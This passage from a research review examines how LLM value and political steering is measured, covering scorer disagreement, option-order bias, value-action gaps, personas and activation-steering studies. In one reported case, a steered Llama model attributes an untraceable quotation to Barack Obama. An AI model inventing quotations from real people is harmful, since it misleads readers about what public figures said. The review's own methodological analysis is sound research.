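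A low rank in free text can also mean that a value seldom came up. ValueLlama detected universalism 4.5% of the time, but the models nearly always supported it when it appeared. It detected self-direction 28% of the time, and the models' support for it was much more mixed.

### Missing evidence and zero effects

The researchers also tested whether a model's free answer resembled its ratings of the same situation more than its ratings of another situation from the same collection. The median difference in cosine similarity was 0.07, and the difference was positive for all 18 configurations. They still decline to conclude that any model has one value profile across formats, because they had decided in advance to require usable data for at least 80% of the situations in each of the four collections. No configuration met that requirement, mainly because ValueLlama found no value in 46.9% of the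 free answers.

A blank score is a missing measurement, so counting it as zero can distort an average. If 50 of 100 free answers have an average similarity of 0.30 to the ratings and the scorer finds nothing in the other 50, entering zero for the blanks would halve the average to 0.15. The researchers read eight answers that ValueLlama had left blank but another scorer had rated strongly, and all eight contained an explicit value statement. These cases show that a blank may be the scorer's failure, but eight selected cases can't give an error rate.

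Steering could change how often the scorer detects a value at all. A benevolence prompt might lead a model to write more openly about caring, so the scorer would detect benevolence in more answers. The average score would then rise even if the advice stayed the same. Reporting how often the scorer detects each value before and after steering would show whether this had happened.

Letting models decline to choose creates a similar problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then make decisions in AIRiskDilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, its value rankings from the two tests correlated at about 0.2. Allowing it to answer "equal preference" or "depends" on the abstract comparisons raised this to about 0.7, because the researchers excluded those neutral answers. When they allowed neutral answers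 on both tests, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because those models made too few firm choices in the dilemmas to give a dependable ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried steering each model by giving it its own abstract ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the decisions closer to the ranking, and in the Claude models it moved them further away.

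### The scorer as part of the instrument

The researchers ran five scorers on the same free answers. Two scored the extracted statements, one using ValueLlama and the other using DeBERTa, a smaller language model used here to detect whether a value is present. Two more applied DeBERTa directly to the answers, one to single sentences and the other to the whole answer. The fifth, from *Value FULCRA* (2023), labels each answer as −1, 0 or 1 on each of the ten values.

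Three people also labelled 200 of the answers, and the researchers compared three of the scorers with the majority label. The last column gives the probability that a scorer ranks a value people marked present above one they marked absent. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Scorer | Answers with any value found | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted statements, ValueLlama | 53.1% | 0.585 |
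| Extracted statements, DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.784 |
| Single sentences, DeBERTa | 97.1% | not tested |
| Whole answer, DeBERTa | 97.1% | not tested |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 0.893 |

FULCRA comes closest to the human labels, though its agreement figure covers only 91 of the 200 answers. It typically finds several values in each answer and gives the top two almost identical scores, so it would suit a researcher checking whether benevolence is present, but not whether benevolence outranks universalism. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since the annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss kappa of 0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

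Universalism ranks ninth when ValueLlama scores the extracted statements and first when DeBERTa scores them. DeBERTa's practice of detecting a value whether the text supports or opposes it can explain little of this gap, because when ValueLlama detected universalism, it almost always labelled the text as supporting it. Universalism's fall from second on the PVQ-40 to ninth in free answers may therefore come from the scorer rather than the models.

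General-purpose models make a related mistake. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked 20 models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In a steering study, this error would inflate the measured change in benevolence. Suppose that steering toward universalism raises the number of universalist answers from 10 to 50 out of 100 and doesn't change the number of benevolent answers. A judge with this error rate would label about 12 of the 40 additional universalist answers as benevolent, and so report an off-target shift that didn't happen. The prompt listed only the names of the values, so adding definitions might reduce the error.

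In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a judge built from two GPT-4.1 models agreed with human labels less than two human annotators agreed with each other. The judge's kappa with the human labels was about 0.62, while the annotators' kappa was 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on whether the text supported those values.

Untrained readers agree much less. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people label Schwartz's values in 5,211 social media posts. Agreement between people was low, and agreement between people and an off-the-shelf GPT model was even lower. Yet *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that a model predicted the average label for posts from the same dataset better than the typical annotator did, with an error of 1.45 against 1.74. The two studies used different labelling methods, but their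 results would be compatible even if the methods had been the same. Averaging cancels out differences between readers, so a model can predict the average label without agreeing closely with any one reader.

### Text scoring against questionnaires

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), who developed ValueLlama, argue in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* that scoring free text works better than questionnaires. They tested 17 models with self-report questionnaires, with a variant of these called ValueBench, and with ValueLlama's scores for open answers.

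On both questionnaire methods, nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively across models, even opposed ones, apparently because some models endorsed everything more than others did. Centring the scores didn't restore Schwartz's circular structure, whereas the text scores followed it fairly well. Ye and colleagues then checked four pairs of similar values from different theories, which should correlate positively. The average correlation was 0.57 for text scoring, 0.21 for self-report and −0.01 for ValueBench. Benevolence was an exception, correlating with "concern for others" at 0.79 on ValueBench and only 0.38 in the text scores.

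Part of the advantage may come from the scorer. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values relate to one another and uses this to produce coherent scores. If it has learned that caring people rarely seek power, it could lower the power score of a caring answer that says nothing about power. The scores would then form a circle whether or not the models' values have that structure.

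The text scores also predicted which models were safer, with 85.6% accuracy against 56.7% for self-report and 67.8% for ValueBench. But the text used in this test came from answers to prompts in the same family of safety tests that supplied the safety ratings. The questionnaires had no such overlap, so the comparison favours text scoring.

ValueLlama reportedly identified whether an item supported or opposed a value correctly 91.5% of the time, but 146 of the 200 test items supported their value, so always answering "supports" would have been right 73% of the time. The items came from questionnaires, which state values much more plainly than advice does. This may help explain why ValueLlama did little better than guessing when compared with the human labels in *STONIC*.

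### Option order

The order of the options affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second. The typical bias was about 7 percentage points in size, but the median with direction included was only about 2 points because the biases ran both ways. Ministral 8B chose the first option 66% of the time.

Pooling results across models can hide biases like these. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses, each representing a cultural region, and balanced the positions of the responses almost perfectly. It reports negligible position effects across the models combined. Even so, up to 15.6% of the choices for a region were made when its response came first, compared with 10% under an even spread.

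A fixed order can also hide successful steering. Suppose an unsteered model always picks the first option, and the benevolent option always comes first. The model scores 100% before steering, so steering can't raise its score. If the researcher presents each pair of options in both orders, the model scores 50%, and an increase after steering can be detected. A model with no preference would also score 50%, so the researcher should report how often the model picks the same option in both orders.

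Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show how much averaging can hide. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies within it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. One swapped pair was enough to count as a change, but some changes were large. In one case, physical harm fell from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking.

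When averaged over orders and severity levels, the rankings for four of the five models were neat and very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer's first word with reasoning turned off, so models that reason before choosing might be more consistent.

### Agreement on decisions

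Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found much closer agreement between formats in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The main analysis used 18 moral dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. The models rated both courses in 24 different ways, answered binary questions with the order and wording reversed, and stated a decision in their own words. A judge model recorded which course the model chose in each free answer. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers. Across the dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings and the same median correlation with the balanced binary answers.

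Single yes-or-no questions were far less dependable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning, switching between "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" revealed a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from favoring the word "no" and −0.21 from favoring the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no bias on this test (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced those too, the model leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, which reversing the order of the options would not have exposed.

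Several differences could explain why these formats agreed so much better than those in *STONIC*. The models were stronger, and they saw both courses of action before writing their answers. The judge's task was also easier, because it only had to identify a decision and not the values behind it. Formats may therefore agree on what a model would do but still disagree when a scorer rates its text on ten values.

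A steering study could use this by scoring decisions in dilemmas where each option already has a sound value label. The options in Huang's dilemmas don't have such labels, since most of the dilemmas set a moral rule against the greater good. Suitable options for benevolence may be hard to write, judging by the failed trial replies for *Value Portrait*.

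## From value questionnaires to choices and behaviour

Two studies from 2026 examined how far a model's PVQ answers carry over to what it does. Their figures measure such different things that both could come from the same models, even though they seem to disagree. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten models' PVQ-40 scores with their choices in real dilemmas and found a correlation of only 0.32. Yehudai and colleagues (May 2026) found that models prompted to hold a value reproduced human links between values and behaviour, with a similarity of up to 0.88 on one test. Only the May study steered the models that took the PVQ.

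### Choosing among actions in real dilemmas

Huang and colleagues built their dataset, VALACT-15K, from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions per post, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers split these 20 actions into five four-option questions, with each option representing a different value. Two experts were asked to pick the action matching a given value in 50 of the questions, and they were right 91.3% of the time. The labels are therefore much clearer than those in *Value Portrait*.

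Each value appears in two of the five questions about a post, so a model choosing at random would pick it in 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%, of all questions. A value's score is its share of the choices minus this 10%. A model that picked the benevolent action in 3,000 of the 15,000 questions would score 20% − 10%, or 10 points, on benevolence. The researchers centred the PVQ-40 scores in the usual way. This gave each respondent two lists of ten numbers, which the researchers correlated. Neither the 10% subtraction nor the centring affects the correlation, because each takes the same amount from all ten numbers in a list.

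The correlation between questionnaire and dilemma results was 0.32 for the average profiles of the ten models and 0.41 for those of 47 people. The Israeli students' average scores on two questionnaires, the SVS and PVQ, correlated at 0.95, so a questionnaire agrees much less with dilemmas than with another questionnaire. People gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4% of the time, but averaging over 47 people cancels most of that noise, so it can't explain much of the human result.

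As with the questionnaires, average profiles don't show whether people who rate benevolence highly also choose more benevolent actions than others do. Huang and colleagues don't report that correlation, though they released the raw results. The gap between 0.32 and 0.41 also means little, because a correlation of 0.32 over ten points has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The two figures could hardly have differed much, since the average human and model profiles correlated at 0.91 on the PVQ and 0.99 on the dilemmas.

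The ten models' choice profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. One reason may be that some options are better advice. In one post, a separated parent is upset that the other parent will introduce their three-year-old to a new partner without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about their agreement, to focus on the child's fun, or to remind the other parent of the family's traditions. Many people would recommend the meeting whatever their values. If the options for some values tend to be less sensible, every model will choose those values less often than one would expect from its PVQ scores.

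### Recognising a value and acting it out

Huang and colleagues also ran a condition close to steering. They assigned four models a value that one of the four options represented. In the "selection" version, the model had to identify the action that best reflected the value, and in the "adoption" version, it had to answer as someone who strongly held it.

The models identified the matching action 88.7% of the time on average, and about 83.5% of the time for benevolence and achievement. Accuracy fell when they had to adopt the value. It fell most in Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 3.9 percentage points and a maximum of 6.6, for achievement. The researchers call this role-play resistance.

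A model that is right more than 80% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, isn't resisting much. The researchers also found drops of up to 10% when they counted only the questions a model had answered correctly in the selection version, but this comparison exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model gets 89 of 100 questions right in each version, 84 of them in both. Its overall accuracy is the same when role-playing, but its accuracy on the 89 questions it got right in the selection version falls from 100% to 94%.

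Accuracy is still lower for benevolence, so a benevolence prompt has a lower ceiling on this test than most other prompts do. The lower accuracy may come from overlapping options, such as a benevolent action that also keeps the peace. It doesn't fit well with the claim in *Value Portrait* that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence, since GPT-4o was one of the four models, though it had also written many of the options.

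The adoption prompts are an easy test of steering. They all ask what a person with the assigned value would choose, and one tells the model to ignore general ethics and its own opinion. They also describe the value in wording taken from the PVQ. The paper does not compare these accuracies with how often the unsteered models chose the same actions, so it does not show how much steering changed the choices for benevolence.

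### Populations of prompted models

Yehudai and colleagues gave seven open models the PVQ-40 and five behaviour questionnaires, each preceded by a prompt for one dominant value. They repeated every prompt 100 times and combined the answers into simulated populations.

The weighting that worked best on average used data on how many people put each value first. About 53% of people have no single dominant value, so the researchers represented them with answers the model gave without a value prompt. They then correlated the ten PVQ scores across the simulated population and drew a map on which values that rise and fall together lie close to each other. They rotated and resized this map to fit the human one. The similarity score is 1 minus the remaining misfit.

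Under this weighting, similarity to the human map ranged from 0.77 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.88 for Llama-3-70B. Weighting the ten prompts equally lowered the average slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79. This is encouraging for off-target shifts on the PVQ, because it means prompts tend to move the other values roughly as the circle predicts. But the similarity score summarises ten values at once, so one misplaced value could go unnoticed.

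For behaviour, the researchers correlated each of the ten values with each behaviour score, once in the simulated population and once in human data. The similarity score is the correlation between the two sets of correlations. The table gives the results under the same weighting.

| Questionnaire | What the model reports | Average similarity | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether it would keep 15 shekels or give them up for a partner and a charity | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
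| Everyday behaviour | How often it did 85 things in the past year | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five | How well 60 statements describe its personality | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Donation causes | How likely it is to give to nine kinds of cause | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Prosocialness | How often it helps, shares and comforts | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

Four of the five measures are self-reports about habits, intentions or personality, and a language model has no past year of behaviour to report. Only the charity game involves a decision, but the model has no money to lose, and the human data come from 46 students. The prosocialness scale gives a single score, so its pattern consists of about ten correlations, which may be why the models' results vary so much.

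Another experiment comes closer to testing whether PVQ answers carry over to other questionnaires. The researchers replaced the value prompt with a PVQ that a value-prompted model had already filled in. Average similarity on the behaviour questionnaires fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Llama-3-70B and the two GPT-OSS models stayed above 0.60, while Flan-T5-XXL, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-235B fell below 0.20. Some models can evidently infer from PVQ ratings how such a person would answer other questionnaires, while others need the value named and defined.

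### Why a weak link and a strong one can both be right

The 0.32 comes from comparing ten values within an average profile of unsteered models, while the similarities in the table come from comparing patterns of correlation across many differently prompted models. Such a pattern can match human data very well even if no single steered model behaves as its PVQ scores suggest.

In the invented example below, one model answers the PVQ and plays the charity game under four value prompts. In the game, 1 means keeping the money, 4 means being undecided and 7 means giving it up.

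| Value in the prompt | PVQ benevolence | Charity game |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Universalism | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Security | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Power | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The two columns correlate at almost exactly 1, but the model leans toward keeping the money under every prompt. With the benevolence prompt, it describes itself as very benevolent and still doesn't give. A researcher would conclude that its behaviour doesn't match its questionnaire answers.

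The similarity score also discards the strength of the correlations. Suppose that generosity correlates with benevolence, security and power at 0.3, 0 and −0.3 in people, and at 0.9, 0 and −0.9 in the simulated population. The two patterns have a similarity of 1, although the correlations are three times as strong in the simulated population.

Yehudai and colleagues also measured values and behaviour in separate runs, so the two scores share only the value prompt. Their correlations therefore reflect differences between prompts, as in the pooled data discussed earlier, not agreement among runs with the same prompt.

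A low correlation between value profiles doesn't mean that steering has failed. Suppose benevolent options are often weaker advice than the alternatives, so that an unsteered model chooses them less often than its PVQ scores would suggest. A prompt might still raise its PVQ benevolence from 4.8 to 5.6 and its share of benevolent choices from 9% to 20%. Both instruments would then show a rise in benevolence, even if the ten-value profiles still correlated poorly. The near-zero correlation between PVQ-40 scores and free answers in *STONIC* also came from unsteered models, so it doesn't mean that steering has failed either.

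A researcher could test this directly with existing materials. They could give one model the value prompts from Yehudai and colleagues, followed by the PVQ-40 and the neutral version of the VALACT-15K questions, which asks only for the most appropriate action. They could then measure how much each prompt shifts the model's answers on each instrument.

### Stated values and chosen actions in one context

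An older benchmark, ValueActionLens, pairs a question about a value with a matching choice in the same context. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics and tested 56 single values from Schwartz's lists in each combination, giving 7,392 cases. A model first rates how far it agrees with the value, under wordings modelled on the SVS and the PVQ. It then picks between an action that expresses the value and one that opposes it.

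The main score is F1, with disagreement as the category of interest:

F1 = 2 × cases with disagreement in both tasks / (2 × cases with disagreement in both tasks + contradictions)

The table shows four of the seven models. F1 is the average over the 12 countries.

| Model | Agrees, then acts against the value | Disagrees, then acts on the value | Contradictions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% | 0.49 |
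| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% | 0.18 |

The models' actions were consistent with their stated values in more than 80% of cases, although the F1 scores look poor and Shen and colleagues conclude that the two align badly. F1 is low because it ignores the many cases in which a model both agreed with a value and acted on it. They estimate that random answers would have an F1 of about 0.3. GPT-4o contradicted itself least but GPT-4o-mini has the highest F1, so the ranking of the models depends on which score is used.

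Some contradictions may also come from the labels. When asked about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value of social power but selected the action of deciding which healthcare provider the family should visit. The dataset labels this action as social power, though it could also express concern for the family.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tested written advice instead of a choice between two actions. It asked four unsteered models which of the ten values they would encourage in a situation, then had them advise the user. A judge model scored the advice for the same values. Agreement between the models' stated values and their advice, measured with a three-category version of F1, was between 0.44 and 0.48, against about 0.30 for random answers. Having the models first reason in four steps lowered agreement by about 0.04 in three of them and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini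 3 Flash.

GPT-4o often said that it would encourage benevolence, but its F1 for that value stayed near the random level. This is weaker evidence than it seems of a gap between what the model says and what it advises. If a model says "encourage" nearly every time, the two rarer categories lower its F1, as they do in ValueActionLens. The scoring also treats advice that doesn't mention a value as neutral toward it, so a kind answer about something else counts as a mismatch.

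### Student studies of personas

Five bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, from June 2026, tested whether a persona or a similar prompt brings a model's stated values and actions closer together. Most of the work used fairly small models. Four theses used 616 scenarios, one for each pairing of 56 values with 11 topics, and offered six actions ranging from strongly for the value to strongly against it. A narrower gap between stated values and actions isn't evidence of steering toward a value, because the personas didn't target the value under test, and a model that rejects benevolence in both its statements and its actions also has no gap.

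In *Exploring the value-action gap*, Lakerveld (2026) wrote 12 personas from survey variables such as religiosity and social trust. Moderate personas reduced the distance between stated values and actions in all six models reported. In Qwen3.6 27B, the distance fell from 0.64 to 0.38, out of a maximum of 2. But the model's F1 barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68, and in one Gemma model F1 fell significantly.

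Moderate answers alone can produce this result. If the six options are spaced evenly from −1 to 1, a model that strongly agrees with a value (1.0) and picks a mildly supportive action (0.2) has a distance of 0.8. If a persona makes it mildly disagree (−0.2) and pick the same action, the distance halves to 0.4, but its opinion and action are now on opposite sides of zero. Extreme personas raised F1 to 0.80 in Qwen3.6 27B, because their actions usually fell on the same side as their strong opinions. Personas with conflicting beliefs helped less and widened the distance in GPT-OSS 20B.

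*Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making* (Schnell, 2026) found a similar split with 40 profiles that had scores from 1 to 5 for courage, justice, temperance and wisdom. In Gemma 4 26B, balanced profiles reduced the distance by 20.5%, while F1 stayed near 80%. Profiles with low virtue scores increased the distance.

That 80% isn't comparable with the scores from ValueActionLens, because Schnell made agreement the category of interest. Without a profile, the model contradicted itself in 178 of the 616 scenarios and had an F1 of 0.81. Those figures imply that it agreed in both tasks about 382 times and disagreed in both about 56 times. With disagreement as the category of interest, the same answers would give an F1 of 112/(112 + 178), or 0.39.

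Lekkerkerker (2026), in *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, tried 64 moral profiles on three models with one to three billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, 41 profiles reduced the distance but only 13 reduced the number of contradictions. In Gemma 2 2B, one profile reduced the distance and 16 reduced the number of contradictions. A researcher could therefore call the same profiles a success or a failure in either model, depending on which score they used.

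In *Can Emotional Profiles Help Language Models Predict Value-Aligned Actions*, Onen (2026) put models in an imagined emotional situation before the test. Disgust raised F1 by 0.25 in Llama 3.3 70B, and joy lowered it by 0.19 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The emotions mostly changed the chosen action in Llama and the stated value in Qwen. But in the action task, models had to choose the action that best fitted the value, not the one they would take, so the task resembles the selection version of VALACT-15K more than a test of behaviour. In *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, Biró (2026) used profiles based on Maslow's theory of needs and found only modest effects on the models' choices.

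## Steering toward an ideology or a national culture

An ideology is less clearly defined than a single value. Being left-wing can involve views on taxes, policing, religion and migration, and people who agree on one of these often differ on another. Anyone designing a test of political steering therefore has to choose which issues to cover as well as a format. If two tests give different results for a model steered to the left, the model may be answering the same question differently in each format, or the tests may cover different parts of the ideology.

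### Forced and free answers to the Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test (PCT) is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose among four levels of agreement, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten unsteered models, all now old. When the prompt didn't insist on a choice, even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked no option for about a quarter of the propositions. Most earlier studies had forced an answer.

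The wording of the question also mattered. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" a proposition, rather than for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. A two-point change in Mistral's economic score after a left-wing prompt would therefore be no larger than the change one word can produce. The remedy is to repeat the test with many wordings. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which also steers models by changing their activations, uses 11 paraphrases of each statement in each of 14 languages.

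Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts taking a clear stance on the same propositions. GPT-4 classified the stances, and its labels almost always matched those of human annotators. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction.

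Röttger and colleagues describe the free answers as more right-wing and more libertarian. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from left to right, and 69% to 85% of those on social propositions were from authoritarian to libertarian. But every change was also from agreement to disagreement, so the models may have been more inclined to agree when choosing from a list. The effect of this on a score depends on how the test words its propositions. If most of the economic propositions a model had agreed with were left-wing, disagreeing with more of them would make it look more right-wing, even if its politics had nothing to do with the change. Pairing each proposition with its opposite, as questionnaires with reversed items do, would separate the two explanations.

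### A political direction inside the model

Most conversational models answer political questions left of centre by default but can be steered to any part of the spectrum, according to a comparison of 24 models cited in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026). Several studies have looked for a direction in a model's activations that steers its political answers.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small open models to write statements as each of 552 US politicians. They used the models' activations to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which places politicians between liberal and conservative based on their votes. For politicians left out of the fitting, the best predictors had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores. Without refitting, combinations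 of these predictors also correlated with the slant of 400 news outlets, at 0.72 to 0.80.

This is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to politicians. But both tests start from a name, so they show that the models can place names on a common scale, which might not affect what the models write. To test whether it does, Kim and colleagues steered the models along the direction while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated each essay on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Its ratings of a sample of the essays agreed closely with the average ratings of a politically mixed group of ten people (intraclass correlation of 0.91).

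When the researchers steered at least 64 of each model's attention heads (components that pass information between words), steering strength correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The effect was strongest for immigration and abortion and weakest for free speech and trust in science. None of the nine issues is mainly about taxes, wages or welfare, so we can't tell from the essays whether the same vector would move a model on the PCT's economic scale.

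Whether steering seems to work can also depend on which issues are tested. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that prompts changed models' stances on some issues, but no prompting technique they tried changed stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians.

A vector can also change a model's political style without changing its position. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, derived a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The direction ranks the Republican tweet as more Republican in 94.5% of pairs with one tweet from each party. Tam then steered the model while it completed 150 prompts on contested issues.

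Steering reversed the stance in some completions. The model called Medicare for All "more equitable and effective" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. But when prompted about repealing Obamacare, it opposed repeal in both directions, attributing the objection to a Democratic senator when steered left and to medical associations when steered right. When prompted about adding seats to the Supreme Court and steered left, it attacked the idea in a quotation it attributed to Barack Obama, which Tam couldn't trace. A judge looking for partisan cues might count that completion as a move to the left, while a judge looking only at the policy position would count it as a move to the right.

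This is a plausible result of training on tweets labelled by party, since names and phrases can identify a party, just as positions can. Tam gives examples rather than the share of prompts with each outcome, so it isn't clear how often style and stance don't match. Scoring the 150 completions separately for style and stance would show how often this happens.

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores and evaluated it on several political tasks, which is the kind of comparison needed for testing whether instruments agree. A 2026 University of Chicago thesis with the same main title still describes the transfer of such representations between tasks as critically underexplored.

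*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) builds its vectors from pairs of opposed statements derived from the PCT. A change in PCT score would therefore be weak evidence that such a vector had changed the model's ideology. Essays on issues the PCT doesn't mention would be a better test.

### Economic and social views

France's National Front illustrates why a single left–right score can mislead. People usually call the party far right, but the Political Compass website notes that it supports left-leaning economic policies. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, use this example to argue for four separate dimensions, each with a left and a right pole:

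| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Example topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Voting rights, guns, abortion |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, culture |

Hu and colleagues extracted vectors for each dimension from eight open models and used them to steer the models' output. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, the activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about liberty. A vector meant to strengthen support for free markets could therefore also strengthen support for civil liberties. The two effects could cancel on a single left–right scale, and the steering would seem to have failed. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) also computes a separate vector for each ideological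 axis.

With separate scores, it is possible to tell a real disagreement between formats from a difference in coverage. Suppose a vector moves a model to the left by the following invented amounts, all on seven-point scales:

| Topic | Questionnaire | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Social | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The questionnaire and the essays agree on both topics, and they show that the vector is an economic one. A researcher who compared only the economic questionnaire, which shifted by 1.5, with the abortion essays, which shifted by 0.2, might wrongly conclude that the steering didn't carry over to free text. The formats would disagree if the economic essays had moved by only 0.1. The reversals that Röttger and colleagues found are disagreements between formats, because the propositions were the same in both.

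### GPT-4o's left-wing and right-wing personas

A value inventory covers none of these policy topics directly, but people's values differ somewhat with their politics. *Value Portrait*, whose advice ratings appeared in the benevolence case, gave GPT-4o a one-line profile describing it as politically left-wing, centrist or right-wing by its own account. The researchers compared its results with those of 37,498 respondents to the European Social Survey. The table shows the left-wing score minus the right-wing score, calculated from the paper's figures.

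| Value | European respondents | GPT-4o personas |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Benevolence | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Self-direction | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Stimulation | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Achievement | −0.06 | −0.41 |
| Security | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Power | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Tradition | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| Conformity | −0.31 | −0.22 |

The personas match the direction of the human left-right gap on eight of the ten values and come close to its size on universalism, the value that most separates left from right in the survey. They reverse the gap on the other two, making the left more traditional and less benevolent than the right. Their largest gap is on hedonism, where left-wing and right-wing Europeans hardly differ. Across the ten values, the persona and human gaps correlate at about 0.5, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.9.

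The same steering could easily count as a success on a political scale. Such a scale would have questions about taxes or immigration, and the left-wing persona would only have to give more left-wing answers than the right-wing one. The scale would not detect that the right-wing persona had also turned against pleasure. The value inventory measures hedonism whether or not it is relevant to politics, so it can show that a persona is a caricature.

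Part of the conflict comes from how researchers define success rather than from the instruments. Researchers often count political steering as successful if the score moves in the intended direction, so a more extreme answer looks like a better result. *Value Portrait* compares the persona with actual left-wing people, so overshooting counts as an error. A political questionnaire would also show that a persona was exaggerated if researchers compared its answers with those of left-wing respondents.

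The sizes in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the Europeans answered a value questionnaire and GPT-4o rated replies to requests for advice, so it is safer to compare proportions within each column. Among Europeans, the hedonism gap is about a twelfth of the universalism gap, but in GPT-4o it is 1.7 times the universalism gap. The noisy value labels on the replies could account for some of this big discrepancy. Giving the personas the questionnaire that the Europeans answered would remove the difference in instruments.

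The baseline matters here as much as it did for benevolence. Compared with unsteered GPT-4o, the left-wing persona scores 0.19 lower on universalism, 0.41 higher on conformity and 0.43 higher on tradition. Right-wing Europeans differ from the average in the same direction on all three values. A researcher using that baseline might conclude that the left-wing prompt had moved the model to the right.

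The centrist persona is a better control, since it also has a political profile. The left-wing persona scores 0.24 higher than the centrist one on universalism, as expected, but it still scores higher on conformity and tradition as well. On hedonism, the right-wing persona scores 0.57 below the centrist one and the left-wing persona 0.17 above it, so about three quarters of the gap between left and right comes from the model's caricature of the right.

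### One cultural map, two kinds of test

Steering toward a national culture raises the same problems, but *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) put results from two instruments on the same map. It used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values.

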